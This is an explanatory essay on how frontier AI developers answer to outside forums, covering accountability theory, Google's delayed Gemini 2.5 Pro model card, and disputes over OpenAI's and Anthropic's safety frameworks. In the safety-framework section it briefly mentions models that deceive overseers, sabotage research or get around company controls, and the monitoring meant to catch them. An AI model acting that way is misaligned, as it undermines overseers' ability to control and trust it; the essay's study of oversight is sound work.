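# Making frontier AI developers answerable to external forums

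## What it means to be answerable to someone

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They know far more about their models than outsiders do, and their decisions affect people who had no part in those decisions. Governments, researchers and the public therefore want these companies to account for themselves, and the companies do so in several ways. A developer publishes a model card, or system card, with a model to describe its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In an audit, outsiders check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. An incident report describes, for an authority or the public, an event in which an AI system caused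 harm or nearly did.

People use the word "accountability" for several different obligations. A company may have to tell an outside body what it has done without having to give reasons, or have to give reasons without facing any consequences if they are bad. Scholars of public administration have spent decades separating these obligations, mostly with ministers and civil servants in mind, and their distinctions apply fairly well to companies.

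### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Many later writers use this definition. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and defend what it has done. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. It can question the actor and judge the answers, after which the actor "may face consequences".

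The treasurer of a residents' association looks after the money that forty households pay in for repairs. In the information phase, before the annual meeting, the treasurer sends round the accounts, which include €18,000 for a new roof. The phase of questioning and justification takes place at the meeting. A resident asks why the treasurer chose the most expensive of three quotes, and the treasurer says that the two cheaper firms had no insurance. The resident asks to see the quotes, and a neighbour asks why the households never got a vote. Bovens traces the close link between "accountability" and "answerability" to this phase. (Psychologists have run experiments on how expecting such questions changes decisions.) The residents then judge the treasurer's conduct, and may approve the accounts with thanks, cap what the treasurer can spend alone, or elect somebody else.

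Scholars agree on this scheme more than complaints about a vague concept suggest. In *The Public Accountability Review*, Schillemans (2013) reviewed 210 academic papers on accountability from six disciplines. Only about half defined the term, but roughly three quarters of those shared a common core, in which one party answers to another that has a legitimate claim on its work, after the fact and in the three phases above.

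Accountability comes after the fact. If the treasurer had asked the households in advance what kind of roof they wanted, that would have been consultation, which Bovens keeps separate from accountability because nobody in it has to justify anything or face a verdict. A developer that invites public comments on a draft safety policy is also consulting.

The residents can demand an account from the treasurer because they entrusted the treasurer with their money. Nobody entrusted a frontier AI developer with anything in quite this way. Bovens's definition does not require this, however, and a court can hold an official to account without having appointed the official. The forum does need some way to make the actor come forward. For an AI developer, that may be a statute, a contract, public pressure or the developer's own consent, and these differ greatly in how well they work when the developer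 does not want to answer.

### Why publishing is not yet answering

Suppose the treasurer pins the accounts to the noticeboard in the hallway and stays away from the meeting. Residents can read the accounts but can't ask about them. Bovens does not count this as accountability, because transparency need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. The earlier *Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2005) includes among its conditions that the actor must direct the explanation at a specific forum and that there must be a possibility of debate, "not a monologue without engagement".

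*The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (Fox, 2007) challenges the assumption that once information is published, somebody will read the noticeboard and be outraged, and the treasurer will then behave better. Jonathan Fox, who studies development and public institutions, pointed out that publicity works through shame, so it may have little effect on people who feel none, and that exposing the truth often fails to bring justice. He thought it more useful to ask which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions.

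His own answer began by distinguishing "opaque" transparency, where an institution releases information that does not reveal how it actually behaves, from "clear" transparency, where the information does. A line in the accounts reading "repairs, €31,000" is opaque, while the three quotes and the roofer's invoice are clear. He also distinguished "soft" accountability, where the institution has to answer for its conduct, from "hard" accountability, where sanctions can follow as well. Clear information makes soft accountability easier, but neither guarantees hard accountability.

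*Rethinking what counts as accountability*, a later essay by Fox, returns to the saying that sunshine is the best disinfectant and looks for the missing links in the causal chain from disclosure to accountability. For the accounts in the hallway, a resident has to stop and read them, know enough about roofs to notice that €18,000 is a lot, have somewhere to raise it, and get a reply. The chain is longer for a model card, because the reader needs to know which tests a developer would normally run on such a model and which results would be worrying. If the developer publishes two hundred pages but leaves out the test that matters to this reader, nobody at the company has to explain why.

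Publication is still useful. Forums need information before they can ask sensible questions, and Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability. A published document also puts the company on record, but it takes a regulator or a court to later compare what the company wrote with what it did.

### Whether an answer counts if nothing can follow

A treasurer might attend a residents' meeting and take questions all evening, even though the rules don't let the residents vote on the accounts or replace the treasurer. Scholars disagree about whether this is accountability.

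In a chapter of the 1999 collection *The Self-Restraining State* (Schedler and Diamond), the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability (the duty to inform and explain) and enforcement (the capacity to punish). He accepted that an exercise with one part missing could still be an act of accountability, though a diminished one. GSDRC, a research centre on governance and development, uses nearly the same pair in its guidance but requires both. Brandsma (2007), in *Accountability deficits in European 'Comitology' decision-making*, found that some writers use accountability to mean "giving account", which need not expose anybody to consequences, while others use it to mean "holding to account".

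Richard Mulgan, an Australian scholar of government, belongs with the stricter group. So does Bovens, who thinks the possibility of sanctions, whether or not the forum uses them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. But Bovens dislikes the word "sanction". Taken literally, it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. It also suggests that forums exist to find fault, when they often approve of conduct and sometimes reward it. He therefore uses the milder "may face consequences", which covers everything from fines and criminal penalties to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. An audit office may expose waste, for example, leading parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency.

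The milder wording makes the third phase a weak test. If bad publicity counts as a consequence, nearly every well-known company faces consequences for nearly everything it does. Fox's point about the shameless also applies here, since a bad headline may hurt one company badly and another hardly at all. An assessment therefore has to identify which consequences could follow and how much they would matter to the company.

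In *Accountability*, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg takes a narrower position, complaining that the concept's popularity has diluted it and trying to recover a core. In Lindberg's account, accountability includes the forum's right to sanction an actor only for failing to justify its decisions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists this among the features Lindberg finds in every accountability relationship. Under such a rule, the residents could dismiss the treasurer for refusing to explain the choice of an expensive roofer, but not for the choice itself. This distinction is useful when reading rules on AI, because a law can punish a company for ignoring a question yet leave it free to act as it likes once it has answered, and another law can do the reverse.

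The disagreement over whether answerability includes consequences is partly about words. One can avoid that part by defining "answerability" as the duty to inform a forum and justify one's conduct when it asks, and treating consequences separately. The rest is a factual question about whether a powerful actor will keep answering if nothing happens when it stops.

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the three-part definition to AI, drawing among others on Maranke Wieringa, who in 2020 had used Bovens's scheme to sort the literature on accountability for algorithms. Kun argues that there is no accountability without sanction, since the sanction is what can compel the actor to take part at all. His historical example is clause 61 of the Magna Carta of 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring an offence to the king or the chief justice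 and claim immediate redress, backed by the armed force of the rest. The clause illustrates all three phases well, but the arrangement was perhaps not stable, since King John had the pope annul the charter within three months and later versions left the clause out. The only sanction was also civil war, which is hard to use over a small matter.

### Answering to oneself

So far the forum has been someone other than the person giving the account. In his 2005 chapter, Bovens defined it more broadly. The forum could also be a "virtual" entity, such as God or conscience for a devout Christian, or the general public for a public manager. By that definition, a treasurer who goes over the books alone and worries about whether the roof was worth the money would be giving an account of a kind.

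Conscience is a limiting case of a forum, and it fits awkwardly with the conditions for public accountability that Bovens set out a page later. They require that outsiders can follow the account-giving and that the forum can debate and judge. Conscience may judge, but nobody else can follow the account given to it. The wording also became firmer, from an actor who "feels" an obligation in 2005 to one who has an obligation in the 2007 definition.

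Mulgan objected to any stretching of this sort. In *'Accountability'*, a 2000 paper whose subtitle calls it an ever-expanding concept, he held that the core sense of the word is one party calling another to account for its actions. Writers had since applied it to the internal side of officials' behaviour, to institutions that restrain officials by other means, to ways of making officials responsive to public wishes, and to democratic dialogue in which nobody is called to account. Mulgan found each extension easy to understand, because all of these things are close to the core practice, but he worried that the wider use weakens the importance of external scrutiny.

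Mulgan seems to have the stronger argument where companies are concerned. A person at least knows what they did, and their conscience can be hard to silence. An organisation has no conscience, only committees whose members are paid by the organisation they are judging. When a developer says that it holds itself to account, it usually means that some employees must answer to other employees. The company as a whole has not answered to anyone. The internal arrangement may still be a real and valuable relationship between an actor and a forum, and Bovens regards accountability to superiors within an organisation as indispensable to every external kind.

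Under self-accountability, the developer itself decides what it is asked, what standard it is judged by and what consequences follow. An internal safety board would be an example if it applied the company's own framework and the chief executive could set its findings aside.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguished accountability as a virtue, the quality of an organisation that behaves openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. A developer could have the virtue without the mechanism, so saying that it is not answerable does not accuse it of bad faith. Its staff might test their models carefully and publish the embarrassing results, but outsiders would still depend on the next management choosing to do the same.

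Voluntary accountability is different from self-accountability. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. *A matter of information, discussion and consequences?* (Fraussen, Albareda and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition by the political scientist Christel Koop, in which an actor commits, without having to, to informing another actor and explaining its conduct, and may face sanctions for that conduct. A developer that invites auditors, lets them choose their questions and accepts that they will publish the answers has volunteered for accountability that can have real consequences. If the developer writes the questions and owns the report, it still mostly answers to itself, even though outsiders are involved. In most arrangements, outsiders control one element and the company controls the others.

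### Scoring the phases separately

A relationship can be strong in one phase and weak in another, so a single verdict of "accountable" or "unaccountable" loses most of the detail. *The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) proposes keeping that detail by treating information, discussion and consequences as three axes and placing each relationship in the resulting cube according to how intense each element is. Relationships range from the bottom corner, with almost none of the three, to the opposite corner, where the forum learns a lot, argues with the actor about it and can act on it afterwards.

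Real accountability relationships can be strong on some of the three dimensions and weak on others. Brandsma, in *Accounting for input in comitology committees*, surveyed and interviewed Dutch and Danish civil servants whose subordinates sat on the committees that help the European Commission put EU law into effect. These superiors could generally reward or punish what their subordinates did there, but they did not actively process information about it and seldom discussed it with them. Fraussen and colleagues applied the same dimensions to interest groups in the EU. They found that business groups more often gave their members opportunities for discussion and a say in how the group was run, while citizen groups concentrated on supplying information.

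Larkfield is an invented AI developer. It publishes a long model card with every model but answers no questions about it. Before each release, it invites a testing group for three weeks, shows the group unpublished results and answers most of its queries. However, Larkfield can veto what the group publishes and need not invite it again. A regulator receives a short annual summary and can fine the company for false statements, but has never replied to a summary. Larkfield might score as follows on an illustrative scale from 0 to 3.

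| Forum | Information | Discussion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The invited testing group | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The regulator | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single forum has the best score in every column, so combining the best scores (3, 2 and 2) overstates the scrutiny Larkfield is under. The testers know the most but have the least power to act, while the regulator has some power but hardly any information. Bovens's example of the audit office and parliament suggests a remedy, in which one body investigates and another acts. For that to work here, the testers would have to be free to pass their findings to the regulator, but Larkfield can veto that.

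The numbers are rough, and two careful people could easily differ by a point. The scores also depend on whether one measures a forum's powers or its habits. The regulator gets a 0 for discussion because it has never asked anything, even if the law would let it. Leidorf-Tidå and Brandsma (2025), in *Account-holding intensity*, argue that measurements tend to count powers or frequency and neglect quality. They propose considering both how often and how diligently a forum holds an actor to account. Similarly, Schillemans mentions three doctoral projects at Utrecht that traced accountability deficits more to the forum than to the actor. The forum did not use its sanctions, cared little about the task, and left available mechanisms unused.

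Discussion gets the least attention in work on AI. Kun describes accountability as a chain of steps, from a forum's request through the response, debate, judgement and sanction to changes in the AI system. He compares this chain with the seven stages of AI auditing described by Ojewale and colleagues. The two broadly match, but the audit stages include no explicit place for debate. An auditor following those stages could gather data, analyse performance and publicise the results without the developer having to defend a decision.

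### Six questions to put to any arrangement

The cube measures how much passes between an actor and a forum. It does not record who set up the relationship or whose standards the forum applies, and AI developers often decide both themselves. Six questions cover both points, along with the three phases.

1. Who chose the forum? A legislature may name a regulator in a statute, or a developer may pick its own reviewer and pay the bill. A reviewer whom the company picked can still be severe, but both sides know who decides on the next invitation.

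2. What must the developer tell it? Whatever a company hands over only because it wishes to, it can stop handing over. It also matters whether the forum sees the original documents or a version after redaction, the removal of confidential passages.

3. Can the forum ask its own questions? Someone working through a list that the company drew up cannot follow an odd answer to wherever it leads.

4. Must the developer give reasons? Sending a document fulfils a duty to inform. A duty to justify goes further, because the company then has to explain why it released a model or changed a rule, and a refusal should cost it something.

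5. Whose standard applies? It might be a law, a professional norm, the forum's own judgement or the company's safety framework. Where the company wrote the standard and can revise it before the review, a pass means less.

6. What can follow, and can the developer withdraw? The possibilities run from an unfavourable article to a fine or a court order. The right to withdraw belongs under the same question, because a developer that can leave whenever it likes can also escape whatever the forum was about to decide.

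## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and the reports that followed

Model cards began as a proposal for machine learning in general. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, suggested that developers publish a short document with each trained model. The document would describe the model's intended uses, how the developer tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender.

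Frontier AI developers kept the name "model card" but changed much of the content. A typical card lists the model's inputs and outputs, summarizes its training data, compares its benchmark scores with those of rivals, and reports some safety tests. The most important of these tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

Developers decide most of what goes into a model card. In July 2023, Google and other companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on their most capable new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and attempts to make the model misbehave. They promised to include dangerous capabilities only as far as public disclosure would be responsible, which leaves each company to judge for itself (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).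 A company could also decide that a model needed no report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it considered the model "not a frontier model" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has since required large developers to publish transparency reports, and the European Union now expects model reports too.

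### Three weeks without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced it as an experimental version of the company's most intelligent model. Koray Kavukcuoglu is chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini.

On 21 May 2024 the British government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a set of voluntary pledges by Google and other leading developers. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they did so. In the eighth commitment they also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing those risks, but the pledges gave nobody the power to demand an explanation.

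Journalists were the first to ask Google about the missing model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune had also asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had examined the model, but Nolan and Kahn reported a week later that Google's statement did not address this. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that Google regarded the release as an experiment to collect feedback and would publish a card with the production version. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had no obligation to answer these reporters and risked only an unfavourable article.

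Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It had seven pages, one of them mostly a table of benchmark scores. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, among its types of evaluation but gave no results from them. The safety figures it published were five percentage changes from an older model, such as a fall of 3.6 points in how often text answers broke its content rules. According to the card, Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council decided on the release.

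Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the document "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or was holding back the results until the full release. A forum with the power to question Google could have asked which explanation was correct. Google's spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version.

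Google expanded the card to 17 pages on 28 April. The 9 May update of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without suitable safeguards. The model had reached a lower alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google wrote that it would test more often and speed up work on its safeguards. On one set of hacking tasks, the March version solved 75 of the 76 easy ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones.

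This was much more informative than the first version. But Google mentioned outside testers without naming them, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it reported only its internal results. It also explained that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Readers of the card could not make Google say which results for 2.5 itself it had on 25 March.

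### The parliamentarians' letter

Members of the British Parliament first took the matter to their own government. A written question of 24 June asked whether the science secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments, and another on 2 July asked for an assessment of that compliance. By convention, ministers have a duty to answer such questions, but Google did not have to say anything. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the first reply, in which the junior minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers. Parallel Parliament also records that the second question received the same reply word for word, so the member who had asked for an assessment did not get one.

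PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) put the complaint to Google DeepMind's chief executive on 29 August. PauseAI is an activist group whose volunteers had emailed members of Parliament asking them to sign. The letter had 60 signatories according to news reports, and the group's page now lists 63, from both Houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and identify the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, with dates.

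The signatories wrote as individuals, so they got publicity but had no right to a reply. A parliamentary committee has more standing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for instance, has heard evidence on AI from Google's global head of human rights, with transparency and accountability among the themes.

Some of the letter's complaints were stronger than others. The commitments it cited set no deadline for publishing a report, so Google's lateness violated a reasonable expectation more clearly than it violated the text. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes a similar distinction, alleging that Google violated the spirit of the first commitment and explicitly violated the eighth. The second charge is harder to rebut, because reporters had asked Google about government testers and it had not told them. A passing reference to outside testers explains very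 little, even if, as Google could have argued, the text calls for a general explanation rather than names with every model.

A Google spokesperson responded that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and disclosed that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

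A gap in the model card led reporters to ask Google a question, which it answered nearly five months after they first asked. The answer was specific and somewhat awkward for Google, since the government institute testing the model had received it after the public did, too late to influence the decision to release it. Neither article quotes Google on why the institute got the model late, what counts as deployment, or a timetable for future reports.

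### What three longer reports left out

By then Google had published a fuller report on the model, dated 27 June. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared it with OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4. They used STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Righetti and others had developed after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria include whether a report gives a sample question, how human experts did on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

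Two of the three authors scored most of the evaluations separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one author did the initial scoring of Google's report. They sent their findings to each company's safety team and invited objections, though the companies did not have to respond. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the comparison probably makes the industry look better than it is.

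| Report | Criteria met at least partly | A notable omission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | How an easier version of a virology test might have affected the result |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | A sample from a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Scores of human experts |

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, which Google had omitted, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of one test, but it still gives readers more reason to ask why Google thought the model fell short of the critical level.

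Anthropic's omission also makes its results hard to interpret. It said its private questions covered biological weapons and steps in weaponising them, but not whether answering them required a fact or a plan, which are very different tests. A single example, with the dangerous details removed, would have helped.

Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. No developer fully described how it had prompted and equipped the model during testing, although a model can score far lower when testers do this badly. No developer stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion either, so outsiders could not tell how close a model had come to failing. Reed and colleagues accept that security or commercial secrecy may explain some of the gaps, and suggest that companies show the withheld details to an independent party who can vouch for them in public. Other gaps look easier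 to close. For each of the other 16 criteria, the researchers found at least one report that met it at least partly, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

### Who runs the tests

Even a well-written report may consist mostly of the company's own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. In an internal evaluation, the developer typically chooses the test, runs it, interprets the score and decides whether to publish it. Even if its staff are scrupulous, the developer is then close to being accountable only to itself.

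The remaining third is less independent than it may seem. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of this work, a larger share than chance would produce. This funding is not proof that anyone softened a result, and a shortage of expertise could explain some of the overlap. But if a few funders changed their priorities, several developers could lose their outside testers at once. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and a count of evaluations does not measure how much each one influenced a release decision.

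### Reporting since the letter

Google's practice has improved in some respects. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list on its website, dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. By August 2026 the list also included separate cards for smaller and more specialised versions. Bankston had worried that Google's promise of a full safety report "once per model family" would leave such variants without results of their own. However, a separate card does not guarantee separate tests for dangerous abilities. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts testing its models, including Gemini 3.

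In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan received a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute access to their models before release. The question presupposed that the institute had received such access to Gemini 3. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute tests, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore learns about this testing when a developer or the institute chooses to disclose it.

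Disclosure across the industry seems to have worsened in 2025. The December 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers on how much they disclose, gave an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, which may account for part of the fall.

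Doubts have also come from inside OpenAI. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' article that month, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Readers cannot tell from this general assurance whether the company left anything important out of its reports.

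Politicians and at least some developers now question whether voluntary reporting is enough. The chair of the House of Commons science committee has asked the government whether it still thinks developers' voluntary commitments are enough. In July 2026 Hassabis, who had received the parliamentarians' letter, called for an American-led global watchdog, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

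### What outsiders can do with a card

Critics could fault Google's model card in detail because Google had published one. TIME noted that at the end of August 2025, xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, a model from July. Outsiders therefore had less to check. The STREAM comparison and the mapping of evaluators both depend on published reports.

A model card also records what a company claimed on a particular date. PauseAI used archived copies of the Gemini card to show that Google first mentioned outside testers in it on 28 April. Similarly, because Google admitted that its model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, a legislator or regulator can later ask what became of the promised response. They would find it much harder to ask about a threshold that the company had never mentioned.

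Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test as well. In its o3 report, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. o3 and its predecessor o1 each scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no improvement. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model was in fact better at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had not ignored the recommended method, because SecureBio had not yet published the harder version when OpenAI wrote its report. The discrepancy could be explained because OpenAI had described the version it used.

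## Safety frameworks and who can ask why a company changed or broke its rules

A developer publishes a model card once a model exists but writes its safety framework in advance, so outsiders can later check whether it did what it promised. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each have a framework, and after the 2024 Seoul summit all four had promised governments that they would follow theirs.

### How a framework works

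The frameworks differ in detail but share a structure, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that hold back today's attackers, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs certain safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards for Critical models should be, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

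Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. Staff write up the results in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. It may ask for outside opinions but does not have to. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

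The board therefore has power over the chief executive, but nobody outside the company has a comparable role. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the thresholds in doubtful cases and can amend them afterwards. It may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival, but it also judges whether it has kept those promises.

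A precise limit leaves less room for interpretation, but it still leaves some. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

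Gallagher's article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and is openly critical of the companies. In February 2026 the group asked Google whether it had published new risk tests for an upgraded reasoning mode called Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that the tests of the older underlying model still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. The group had no way to make Google disclose the tests.

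### Whether OpenAI broke its rules with GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for its newest coding model. This was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three relevant tests.

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard its own framework required for such a model. The group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

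The dispute concerns one line in a table. Next to the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI lists what it will require, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff, not the public release, and OpenAI attached no further condition to this requirement.

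OpenAI finds a condition in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. There it wrote that a model could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In a system card note, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

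This reading has some support in the framework, but the plain reading seems stronger. In favor of the first, OpenAI describes the safeguards in the table as specific to the risks beside them. Elsewhere, it requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with any High ability, which would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating were already enough. But where OpenAI wanted conditions in the list, it wrote them in, such as limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity, and Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

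The two readings differ mainly in who has to prove what. Even on the plain reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model could not act autonomously, which the framework lists as an acceptable argument. But it would have needed tests to show this, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checks the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. OpenAI's reading did not require such a report.

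OpenAI applied the High safeguards for hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply them for autonomy. Yet in the same document, it described the hacking results as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy and reported that American government testers had seen the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, asked OpenAI and the California Attorney General's office about the allegation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI gave its reasons to a reporter and in its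 own system card, but the only body it named as having checked them was the Safety Advisory Group, which its leadership appoints.

In July, a more serious question of the same kind arose about the Critical threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin said that a model in use inside OpenAI seemed to meet the definition and asked whether the company disputed this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI made this costly pause while rewriting the rules that would govern future pauses.

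### What Anthropic gave up in its third policy

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force before Version 3.0, described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment to pause.

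In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced a roadmap for safety work and a series of risk reports. In a risk report, the developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptable and gives its evidence. The policy also has rules on redacting these reports and on external review, including how Anthropic selects reviewers, what access they get and what a review should contain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since reviewed some of the reports. An appendix to the policy sets out commitments that relate to competitors.

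Anthropic (2026) announced the change as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Gallagher quotes a more specific reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and described an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building, so the people judging the model had a strong reason to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

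Karnofsky's argument is good, but it could lead to two remedies. A company that cannot comfortably judge its own models against a burdensome rule can drop the rule or let someone else do the judging. Anthropic mostly did the first. External review only partly achieves the second, because reviewers assess the company's argument but do not decide whether the company must stop.

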